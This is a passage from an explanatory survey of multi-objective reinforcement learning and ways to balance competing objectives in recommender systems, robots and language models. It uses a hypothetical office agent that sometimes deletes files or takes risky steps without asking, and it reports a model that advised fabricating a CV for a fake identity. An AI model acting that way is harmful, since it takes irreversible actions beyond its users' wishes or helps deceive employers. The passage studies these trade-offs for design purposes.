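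The methods differed more clearly on a simulated building-heating task with nine objectives. Three competing methods that store policies exceeded the 100-hour limit, while two conditioned policies finished. The new method reached a hypervolume of 7.93, against 7.28 and 4.29 for the conditioned policies (in units of 10³¹), but its expected utility was only about 1% above the better of the two. The new method's running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives. Liu and colleagues argue that training a conditioned policy for one set of weights can interfere with training it for another, and that the network may produce a dominated policy for weights not used in training.

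Starting with more policies did not always help. On a simulated hopping robot with a fixed training budget, six policies did slightly better than three and clearly better than eleven, because each of the eleven got less training.

### Pinterest's home feed

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, that makes a trade-off of this kind. When someone opens the home feed, a ranking model predicts how likely they are to click on, save or otherwise react to each of about 2,000 posts. A weighted sum of these predictions determines the order of the posts. Staff used to set the weights by hand, with the same values for every user, and a change often took weeks or months to launch.

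The new system leaves the ranking model alone and chooses two of its ranking weights afresh for each request. Each can take seven values, which gives 49 combinations. The system has two objectives: that the user saves a post, and that the user sees a post in the context of related ones. For 1.25% of requests, Pinterest picked a combination at random and logged what happened. Fourteen days of these logs trained a network with two outputs, which estimate the probability of a save and of a related view for any request and any combination. A separate number α, between 0 and 1, then sets the balance between the objectives:

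choose the combination that maximises α × P(related view) + (1 − α) × P(save)

Staff can change α in a configuration file without retraining. Separate value estimates failed in Minecart but work here because the system treats each request as complete in itself. No later action affects the result, so the estimates do not depend on α.

Pinterest's engineers tested 25 values of α offline before exposing any users to them. For each value, they took seven further days of random logs and computed which combination the candidate policy would have chosen for each request. They kept only the requests where the logged combination matched, about one in 49, and averaged the outcomes. Because the logged choices were random, these requests are a fair sample of what the candidate would have achieved. They then discarded the dominated candidates and plotted the rest as a front, from which the people responsible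 for the product could choose.

Three values of α went into live tests, each with 1% of home-feed traffic for two weeks. A "successful session" is one with at least one important positive action. Changes are relative to the fixed weights that Pinterest was using:

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
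| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live changes and conclude that the offline front is good enough for choosing candidates. The front ranked the three policies correctly, but each correlation comes from only three points and can stay high even when every prediction is off in the same direction. At α = 0.21, the front predicted a gain on both objectives, but the live test found a gain on only one.

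The problem is clearer in a second experiment, which gave different groups of users their own α. For the least active group, the front predicted 3.12% more saves under the balanced setting, but the live test showed 1.42% fewer, even though the correlation for that group was still 0.929. A reader can trust such a chart to show which policy favours saves, but should wait for a live test before concluding that no one is worse off.

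Choosing weights for each request also mattered. When Pinterest gave everyone the average of the weights the system had chosen, saves fell by 0.24%, while the full system raised them by 0.12%.

If the system is slow or fails, the feed falls back on the old fixed weights, and staff can return to them at any time. Adding an objective requires retraining. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system optimises immediate reactions and does not capture later effects, such as whether people keep using the service. A manager therefore can't tell from the front how much a setting worsens these later effects.

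### A robot that adjusts its own weights

At Pinterest a person sets α and leaves it fixed, but a robot on rough ground may need a different balance from one second to the next. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot carries a stack of loose boxes on a flat board without edges. Its objectives are to move as instructed and to keep the boxes in place.

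Namura and colleagues at Fujitsu first trained a conditioned policy in simulation, with random weights in each episode. They had to change the rule that adjusts the difficulty of training. The usual rule makes the ground easier when a robot covers little distance, but a robot with a low weight on movement covers little distance because of that weight. They therefore judged progress on each objective according to its weight.

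They then froze this policy and trained a second network to set its weights every 0.08 seconds. The second network gets no direct information about the boxes. Its inputs are the robot's own posture, joint movements and instructions, and estimates derived from them. To prevent unstable switching, training adds a penalty for abrupt changes,

λ‖**w**ₜ − **w**ₜ₋₁‖²

where **w**ₜ are the new weights and **w**ₜ₋₁ the previous ones. The factor λ ranges from 0.02 to 0.5. It is high when the robot is steady and low when its posture or instructions change quickly, so the weights can still move fast in an emergency.

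In one run over a steep slope, the weight on the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still. It fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 on flat ground, rose to about 0.8 on the climb and reached about 0.9 on the way down. Across eight real-world tasks, the robot succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, while a comparable policy with fixed weights succeeded in 54. The advantage was smaller in simulation, where the success rates with two boxes were 69% and 65%.

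It is less clear how much of this comes from adjusting the weights. Namura and colleagues also identified afterwards the best constant weight for each simulated terrain and load. The robot succeeded 73.8% of the time with these constant weights and 69.9% of the time when it adjusted its weights. So the second network mainly saves people from finding a good weight for each situation in advance. The published comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

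The second network also needed its own reward, which combines speed and the stability of the boxes in fixed proportions. The engineers still set those proportions, and the network chooses the behaviour that achieves this balance on a given piece of ground.

### Picking a policy by answering questions

A person choosing from a displayed front has to judge scores. Many people find it easier to say which of two examples they prefer, and a few such answers can be enough to select a policy.

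Suppose the office agent's manager has never thought about weights but would act on a task weight of 0.6 if perfectly consistent. Someone shows the manager a typical week under policy B and one under D. The manager prefers B, so the weight must be above 0.44. The manager then compares A with B and again prefers B, so the weight must be below 0.80. Policy B is best everywhere between those values, so no further question is needed, even though the weight could still be anywhere in that range.

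If the manager gets the second answer wrong, perhaps because the week under A happened to include few risky steps, the weight appears to be above 0.80 and the agent adopts A. The total, by the manager's own standard, falls from 0.75 to 0.65. In every hundred risky steps, the agent takes 40 more without asking or leaving a way to undo them. A mistake on the first question would have led to D and a total of 0.62. Neither mistake contradicts the other answer, so nothing alerts the manager to it.

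A safer method treats each answer as evidence. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, gives the probability that a person with certain weights prefers one option to another:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u_B − u_A)))

Here u_B and u_A are the weighted totals, and *k* measures how reliably the person notices a difference. With *k* = 20, an invented value, the manager prefers B to A 88% of the time. If every weight was equally likely at first, then after two correct answers B has a 72% probability of being the best policy, and the average of the plausible weights is 0.63. After a mistake on the second question, the average is 0.84 and the agent still adopts A, but the weights that favour B retain a 31% probability. If the agent asks the second question again and gets the right answer, the average falls just below 0.80 and the agent returns to B.

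*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning agent built on this model. The agent first learns a separate reward function from each of several people's demonstrations. It then alternates between training on the average of the plausible weights and asking an expert to compare two of its recent episodes. It looks for the pair of episodes for which the less informative of the two possible answers would rule out the most weights.

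How much the agent learns from each answer depends on the scale of the rewards. With *k* = 1, it would treat the manager's choice between A and B as nearly random and learn very little. With very large rewards, a single answer could eliminate nearly all the weights, including the right one. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the average total that a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator earns on it.

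In Peschl and colleagues' first test, an agent on a small grid could spend its time at a fire extinguisher, which was its original task, or lead six lost people to safety. The simulated expert always put the people first. After asking the expert 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone needed 1,000 comparisons to save 5.62 people, and spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues' agent had some advantage, because it was also given 50 demonstrations and the reward for the original task.

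A larger test, in which a delivery robot could also help people and clean floors, included mistaken answers. When one answer in ten was random, the agent's behaviour was noticeably further from what the expert wanted. Even with three random answers in ten, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

Peschl and colleagues also simulated a hostile expert who always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both sets of demonstrations had avoided vases, so no combination of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them. This protection depends on every reward being safe. The delivery reward did not include vases, and the agent broke more of them as the weight on deliveries rose. Programs gave all the answers in these experiments, and people's mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

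The agent in *MORAL* ends up with one policy and has to train further if preferences change. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (2026), Liu, Kong and Zhang proposed a way to make that training more stable. A language model writes several simple reward functions for a robot task, and human comparisons determine their weights. When the weights change, training pushes the policy towards the new optimum and along the Pareto front, so that it doesn't lose performance on the way. The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as unlocking a door. On two tasks it roughly matched a reward designed by experts, and on a third, opening a cabinet, it did better.

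### Reading the user's reactions

An agent can watch how people respond to its actions instead of interrupting them with questions. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) developed an agent that apologises when a person is displeased and then selects another policy. An apology may consist of an acknowledgement, an explanation and an intention to improve, which the agent acts on by switching policy. They describe their approach as the first to use apology to align an agent's behaviour with human preferences. In a later review, also titled *AI apology*, the group suggests that apologies from machines may help after a breach of trust, as they do between people.

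The apology also lets the manager correct a misunderstanding. If the office agent apologizes for editing a file without asking, but the manager was complaining about a late booking, the manager can say so. An agent that changes policy silently doesn't give the manager that chance.

The adaptive-alignment proposal of 2024 by Harland and colleagues extends this approach to agents with many users. A new user starts with a default policy, which the agent may adapt to what little it knows. For example, it might give short answers to spoken questions. For familiar users it stores the policy that suited them last time. After each interaction, a model interprets the user's reaction and estimates how far each objective's weight should move. One version they suggest is

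Δᵢ = αᵢζ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ*) − τᵢ

where ζ is the strength of the reaction, Rᵢ the score on objective *i*, Rᵢ* the ideal score, αᵢ a scaling factor and τᵢ a threshold that filters out small changes.

The hard part is working out what the user was reacting to. Suppose the office agent runs policy B, both ideal scores are 1, and ζ = −1 stands for displeasure. With α = 1 and τ = 0, the formula raises task completion by 0.15 and caution by 0.40, because caution is further from its ideal. If the user was annoyed about a late booking, the agent becomes more cautious and the next booking takes even longer. This is why Harland and colleagues want the model to take context into account. They list correct attribution of displeasure as one of the proposal's two assumptions, and they report no experiments. An agent that selects policies by users' reactions may also come to influence those reactions.

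The other assumption is that the agent can find a better policy once it knows what went wrong. It can calculate the best policy for the new weights and switch to it, or steer by moving to the next policy along the front in the right direction. From B, recalculating for a more cautious user leads to D and raises caution from 0.60 to 0.95. Steering leads first to C, at 0.75. Small steps seem steadier to the user and limit the damage from a misread reaction, but if the user wants D, the agent gets there only after a second displeased reaction.

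Choosing a different stored policy doesn't fix problems that all the stored policies share, but Harland and colleagues note that the reviews may point to objectives that nobody included.

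## Shifting the balance in a trained language model

The Minecart agent picks among a few actions by comparing their estimated values. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers can apply a weight to the model's parameters after training, to the training itself, to the input, or to the probabilities as the model writes.

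All four usually start from a reference model, which has learned to answer in the right style by imitating examples. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores each answer on one objective. Fine-tuning then trains the language model further to raise that score. A penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's probabilities close to those of the reference model, because a model trained only to raise the score tends to get worse in other ways.

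### Merging parameters

The method in *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes one model per objective and then averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_dθ_d

Here θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the model tuned on objective *i*. For the office agent, a developer would tune one copy for task completion and another for caution. With a weight of 0.6 on the task, each parameter of the merged model is 0.6 times its value in the task copy plus 0.4 times its value in the caution copy. After these two training runs, the developer can produce any number of balances by changing the weights, without further training.

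It is surprising that this works, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters. For example, if a tiny model outputs the product of its two parameters, the settings (1, 3) and (−1, −3) both give 3, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Averaging is much less likely to fail in this way when the copies start from the same reference model and stay close to it, so merging requires models with the same architecture and starting point.

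*Rewarded soups* claims that merging efficiently yields Pareto-optimal solutions. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that theory does not guarantee this, because with the usual closeness penalty, the best policy for a given weight may be one that merging cannot produce. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a short position paper, suggests that merging might work for objectives that go together but not for objectives that compete. This would be a serious weakness, since people mostly want an adjustable balance for competing objectives.

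### Training one model per weight

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which applies the weight during training. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For each pair, let *g* be how much training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the other, compared with the reference model. DPO minimises −log σ(βg), where σ turns any number into a probability and β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

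MODPO takes its pairs from one objective. The other objective enters through a margin *m*, which is the preferred answer's score on that objective minus the other answer's score. With a weight of *w* on the first objective, the loss becomes −log σ(z), where

z = (βg − (1 − w)m) / w

Rearranging gives

βg = wz + (1 − w)m

Training moves *z* towards the difference between the two answers on the first objective, so the model's preference between them becomes a weighted sum of their differences on both objectives. Suppose the office agent can delete an old folder at once or ask first, and deleting is better by 1 on the task and worse by 2 on caution. Then βg = w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2. Training makes deletion more likely than it was in the reference model if the task weight *w* is above two thirds, and less likely if it is below.

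*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* describes MODPO as theoretically equivalent to reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, and more efficient in practice. However, each new weighting of the rewards still requires a new model, and the paper did not test the method on multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning.

### Supplying the weights as an input

A single model can cover many weights if it learns to read them. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) write each example answer's scores into its prompt, and the model learns by imitation to produce answers with the stated scores. When someone uses the model, a formula turns their weights into scores to request. An objective whose weight is at least 1/d, where *d* is the number of objectives, gets the maximum score. Below that, the requested score is

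r_min + d × w × (r_max − r_min)

With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 set target scores of 1 and 0.5. Equal weights set both targets to 1, which may be impossible to reach if the objectives conflict, and the formula doesn't determine which objective will then fall short. Yang and colleagues report that training takes about 10% of the computing time of a reinforcement-learning baseline.

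In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put each objective's weight in front of the prompt. In each training step, the program draws random weights and the model writes two answers. Reward models score both answers on every objective, and a DPO update makes the answer with the higher weighted total more likely.

The results depend heavily on how the program draws the weights. In a chat task that set helpfulness against harmlessness, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In a summarising task, drawing mostly near-equal weights kept the model close to a single balance. With well-chosen draws, the model's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, of a similar model trained by reinforcement learning, and of merged models trained by reinforcement learning.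 Merging two models, each trained with online DPO on one objective, gave a wider range but worse compromises in between.

Gupta and colleagues caution that weights can guide the outcome but cannot guarantee it. They asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. Their own model advised against it and listed the risks. A model trained by reinforcement learning, given the same weights in the same form, recommended a fake CV with made-up qualifications. An operator therefore can't expect the same weights to produce the same behaviour in different models.

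The weights can also act directly on the parameters. Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method, feeds them into the model's attention layers, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. It keeps some separate parameters for each objective and combines them according to the weights, much as merging does, but it trains the combinations too. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply a similar idea to newer models. They freeze the base model's parameters W₀ and add one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective:

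W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

Each product BᵢAᵢ is an adapter and *c* is a constant. During training the same weights mix the adapters and combine the rewards, so the adapters learn to work together. Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven settings of the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models providing the scores. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, their method compared with weights in the prompt as follows:

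| | Jointly trained adapters | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range of helpfulness scores | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Settings that no other setting of the method dominates | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Steps at which raising a weight lowered that objective's score | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |

With equal weights, the adapters also beat the best of ten models each trained for one fixed weight, by 5.59 to 5.04 on helpfulness and 8.49 to 7.75 on harmlessness. Training for many weights at once evidently did not cause the interference that Liu, Pan and colleagues warned of. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, the adapters' range was only moderately wider than the best competitor's, and on Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes each request among separate adapters had a higher hypervolume.

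In this method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training rescales each objective's scores according to how much they vary within the group. If the answers differ by 0.01 on the task and by 0.3 on caution, equal weights give the two differences equal influence. Karouzos and Aletras found that rescaling raised the hypervolume from 0.848 to 0.874. But because the scaling changes from group to group, the weights do not set a fixed exchange rate between objectives, and nobody can tell from a weight of 0.6 how much caution the model will give up for a unit of finished work.

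Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object to weights for a similar reason, asking what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Their algorithm maximises one objective while keeping the others above a floor. If an objective falls below its floor, the algorithm raises the penalty for the shortfall until the objective recovers. In a test on a small model (1.3 billion parameters), it scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20, so it was better only on harmlessness. Each training run produces one policy that takes no weights as input, so changing the balance means training again. The practical version also sets each floor at a fraction of what an earlier stage of the model achieved, so a company can't be sure the model will meet a fixed standard.

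### Mixing probabilities as the model writes

Shi and colleagues leave the models alone and combine their predictions. Their method, multi-objective decoding, runs one model per objective side by side and scores each possible next token *s* by

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × … × π_d(s)^w_d

where πᵢ(s) is the probability that model *i* gives to the token. The formula follows from the closeness penalty. With the standard penalty, the best policy for reward Rᵢ gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(Rᵢ(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives π_ref(y) × e^((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …)/β), up to a constant, because the weights add up to 1. This is the policy that training on the weighted sum would ideally have produced, and nobody had to train it.

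Suppose the office agent has reached the old folder and its next token is either "delete" or "ask first". The task model gives "delete" a probability of 0.8 and the caution model gives it 0.2. With weights of 0.75 on the task and 0.25 on caution:

| | Task model | Caution model | Product of powers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8^0.75 × 0.2^0.25 ≈ 0.566 | 2/3 |
| Ask first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2^0.75 × 0.8^0.25 ≈ 0.283 | 1/3 |

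An ordinary weighted average would give "delete" 0.65, which is nearly the same. The two rules differ much more when one model is almost certain. If the caution model gave "delete" only 0.001, the average would still be 0.60, but the product rule would reduce its share to about one third. Under the product rule, a low-weighted objective can therefore block an action if its model assigns the action a low enough probability.

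The main version of the method always picks the token with the highest product instead of drawing at random. In the table's example, the agent then deletes the folder at any task weight above 0.5 and asks first at any weight below that. Longer answers contain many such decisions that change at different weights, so the overall change is more gradual.

The derivation is exact for whole answers, but applying it would mean comparing every possible answer, so the method approximates it token by token. Shi and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models with about 7 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 2 generation. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, decoding improved the overall reward by 12.8% compared with merging. It did worse than full retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. The method also works with negative weights. The models must divide text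 into the same tokens, but unlike merged models they can differ in size and architecture.

The drawback is that several models have to run for every token. Kong and colleagues also argue that combining predictions so late loses much of the context behind them and makes the text less fluent. They recommend combining the models' internal states instead, though they admit that their own method for doing this still performs worse than training for a specific balance.

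### Predicting which objectives conflict

Some objectives improve together and need no adjustable balance. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) investigated whether developers can identify these objectives in advance. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives from two public datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which contain scores for each answer on several objectives. People scored the answers in HelpSteer, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback.

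Before any MODPO training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured the conflict rate and the correlation between objectives. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in which the two objectives favour different answers. The correlation shows whether the reference model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the other objective. They calculated it from 400 of the reference model's answers, scored by a reward model. They then trained models at five or six weights for each pair of objectives and compared them with the reference model. Since verbosity can be desirable or undesirable, they trained some models to be more verbose and others to be less so.

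| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer, scores from people* | | | |
| Correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All 5 |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All 5 |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| More words | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Fewer words | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| *UltraFeedback, scores from GPT-4* | | | |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
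| Following instructions | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

On HelpSteer the measurements predicted the results well. Helpfulness traded off against brevity. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the helpfulness score rose from 0.57 to 0.69 and the average answer grew from 41 to 275 words. Pairing helpfulness with correctness required no such trade-off, since both scores were above the reference model's at every weight. Helpfulness was highest in that case, at 0.70, when its weight was only 0.1, so a user who raised the weight would have lowered the score.

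The measurements failed on UltraFeedback, where they suggested that the objectives were compatible, yet every model scored below the reference on the objective paired with helpfulness. Truthfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.51 even when it had 90% of the weight. The answers also became very long and repetitive. Some models averaged about 970 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference, and over 95% of their answers repeated some sequence of four tokens.

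Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition. This shortened the UltraFeedback answers by 59% and raised their average scores by 0.14 on helpfulness and 0.13 on the paired objectives. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, although those answers became about half as long. When the reference model used the same settings, the scores for honesty and instruction-following were now slightly higher than its scores at every weight, as predicted from the measurements. Truthfulness was still lower than the reference model's at every weight, so the new settings did not remove the whole discrepancy.

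It is unclear whether the new answers were better or the reward model just gives repetition lower scores, because the same reward model scored both versions. The comparison between human and AI scores is also confounded, because the HelpSteer models started from Llama 2 and trained for 1,000 steps, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca, an older model, and trained for 400. These differences might partly explain the failure. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores favour long answers more than people's scores do, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

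Even the maximum length of the training examples changed the effect of a given weight. For instruction-following with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the model scored 0.46 on helpfulness and 0.50 on instructions when the limit was 512 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens, which kept nearly all the data instead of half, lowered the scores to 0.38 and 0.40. Developers offering users an adjustable weight need to check the answers at each setting, including their length, rather than rely on either measurement.

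### Reaching a weight that nobody trained

MODPO produces one model per weight, but users may want a weight in between. Tsoi and Dönmez compared two shortcuts for models that balance helpfulness against harmlessness: using the model with the nearest weight, or merging the models on either side. They trained models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and also trained models directly at the midpoints to see how close each shortcut came.

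Averaged over every target except 0.5, the nearest model in the larger set differed from the directly trained model by 1.06 points on helpfulness and 2.32 on harm. Merged models differed by 1.11 and 1.18, and the nearest of only three models, at 0, 0.5 and 1, differed by 2.01 and 2.79. The difference from direct training was too small to detect in five of ten comparisons for merging and in two of ten for the nearest model in the larger set.

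These averages treat the directly trained model as the ideal, and the individual scores cast doubt on that. Higher helpfulness is better, and so is lower harm:

| Target weight on helpfulness | Direct training: helpfulness, harm | Merged: helpfulness, harm | Next lower weight: helpfulness, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | −2.24, −2.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | 0.99, 2.10 |
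| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | 2.42, 5.82 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | 4.47, 9.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | 5.80, 11.76 |

The model trained directly at 0.7 was both less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.6. Likewise, the model trained at 0.9 was worse on both measures than the one trained at 0.8, and the model trained at 0.1 was worse on both than the one trained at 0.2. Three of the five directly trained models were therefore not on the front, and neither was the one at 0.3, which the merged model beat on both scores. At 0.7 and 0.9, the merged model has a large "error" on helpfulness because it was more helpful than the model it should have matched, though slightly more harmful. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so another run could change which models fall short. A developer can still find such cases easily by scoring all the models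 together and discarding the dominated ones.

The mechanisms compare as follows for two objectives:

| Mechanism | Training | Extra work in use | Range of trade-offs | Is the result on the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | One model per objective | A new merge for each new weight | Usually between the two models | No guarantee |
| MODPO | One model per weight | None | The trained weights only | In theory; in practice it can miss |
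| Weights in the prompt | One model | None | Often narrow; can collapse to one or two behaviours | No guarantee |
| Jointly trained adapters | One run, two adapters | A new mix for each new weight | Widest in the tests by Karouzos and Aletras | No guarantee |
| Decoding | One model per objective | Every model runs for every token | Any weights, including negative ones | Optimal for whole answers in theory; approximate in use |

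A company that sets one balance for everyone needs to merge or mix only once, so the extra work hardly matters. The work matters much more if every user has different weights, and putting the weights in the prompt is most practical in that case. None of the mechanisms ensures that the balance will survive later training for another purpose.

### A menu when the weights are unknown

All these mechanisms need somebody to supply a weight or a floor. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train a small set of different policies for people to choose from afterwards. Their method maximises the hypervolume of the whole set. For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), this is the area

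a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂)

The first two terms increase with better scores, and the last subtracts the overlap, so a second policy similar to the first adds little area. If the office agent could keep only two of its policies, B and D would give the largest area, at 0.51 + 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.65. If it could keep three, the best set would be B, C and D, at 0.68, compared with 0.67 for A, B and D. The three-policy menu would therefore include C, which no weighted sum ranks first, and leave out A, which is best for anyone with a task weight above 0.8. A hypervolume method spreads its policies across the front without considering which weights people are likely to have.

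To save memory, the policies share all of one language model except its final layer. The exact calculation considers every subset of policies, so the amount of computation doubles with each policy added, and Mukherjee and colleagues mostly used five. They tested their method on models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which were small or old even in 2024. It dominated Rewards-in-Context in all three comparisons on harmlessness and humour, but in only one of three on harmlessness and helpfulness.

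Methods that offer a range of trade-offs still need someone to choose one. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this choice by recalculating the weights for each block of text to favour the objectives doing worst. This took less than 4.5% longer than comparable decoding methods and gave better worst-case scores than equal weights, but performance fell as the number of objectives grew towards ten. The designer still decides how to trade off the objectives for every user, by choosing to protect whichever is doing worst.

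### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence comes from chat and other tasks in which a model writes one answer and a reward model scores it. Karouzos and Aletras also tested school mathematics with formatting rules and rewriting comments to protect privacy. But an agent that uses tools faces a different problem, because it acts many times in a row and each action changes the situation it faces next.

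Small probabilities therefore add up over a job. Suppose the office agent encounters five folders that it shouldn't delete. If it samples its actions at random and has a two-thirds chance of asking first at each folder, it has only a 13% chance of finishing the job without deleting any of them. Scoring each step separately with a reward model would make the agent look fairly cautious.

The theory behind decoding also needs changes before it applies to agents. It covers only text that the model writes, but an agent also receives replies from tools, which the weights on its objectives do not control. A convincing test on agents would run whole jobs at several weights, count the finished work and the irreversible mistakes, and check whether more weight on caution reduced the mistakes.

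## What weights cannot express, and which limits should stay fixed

The office agent's policy C is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum ranks it first. An agent that follows B on 44% of days and D on the rest averages 0.60 on the task, the same as C, and 0.794 on caution, above C's 0.75. This mixture therefore has a higher weighted total than C whenever caution has any weight. The mixture's total lies between B's and D's, so at least one of those two policies also beats C. If caution has no weight, A ranks first. C comes closest to ranking first at a task weight of about 0.44, where it totals 0.684 and B and D both total 0.709.

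Engineers knew of this limit of weighted sums before it came up in reinforcement learning. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) analysed it for optimisation in general. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) showed that it also applies to learning agents. Trying more weights does not help. In an experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner with 11 different weightings still missed policies where the Pareto front curves inwards, and lost some policies it had already found.

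The same experiment tested the Chebyshev function, which ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. It did much better, though it also missed some policies. If the office agent's ideal score is 1 on both objectives, with weights of 0.4 on the task and 0.6 on caution, C's largest weighted shortfall is 0.16. B's and D's are both 0.24, so C ranks first.

Whether the company needs C depends on whether it accepts mixtures. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach the whole front if policies can choose actions at random, but can miss part of it if policies must be deterministic. If the company can mix B and D, the mixture dominates C. But if it wants at least 0.70 every day, the mixture fails on 44% of days, while C passes as long as its daily scores stay close to their average.

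### Limits and priorities

A hard limit can select policy C, even though no weight does. If the company requires caution of at least 0.70 and maximises task performance within that limit, C ranks first because the other policies that meet the limit, D and E, finish less work.

If the company has no stored policies to filter, it can train the agent by constrained optimisation. A common version adds a multiplier, λ, and maximises

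V_task + λ(V_caution − 0.70)

It works as follows:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that only the task counts.
2. Find the policy with the highest total for the current λ.
3. Measure that policy's caution.
4. If caution is below the limit, raise λ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, lower λ in proportion to the surplus, but never below zero.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when λ settles.

The multiplier acts as a weight: a given λ ranks policies exactly as a task weight of 1/(1 + λ) does. A person sets the limit, and the weight adjusts automatically. This suits people who can say how much caution they need but don't know what a weight of 0.6 would do. The algorithm by Agnihotri and colleagues uses the same idea.

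With the office agent, a limit of 0.70 and λ changing by the full shortfall or surplus, the procedure runs like this:

| Round | λ | Equivalent task weight | Best policy | Caution | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.45 | B | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.43 | D | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 1.05 | 0.49 | B | 0.60 | 1.15 |

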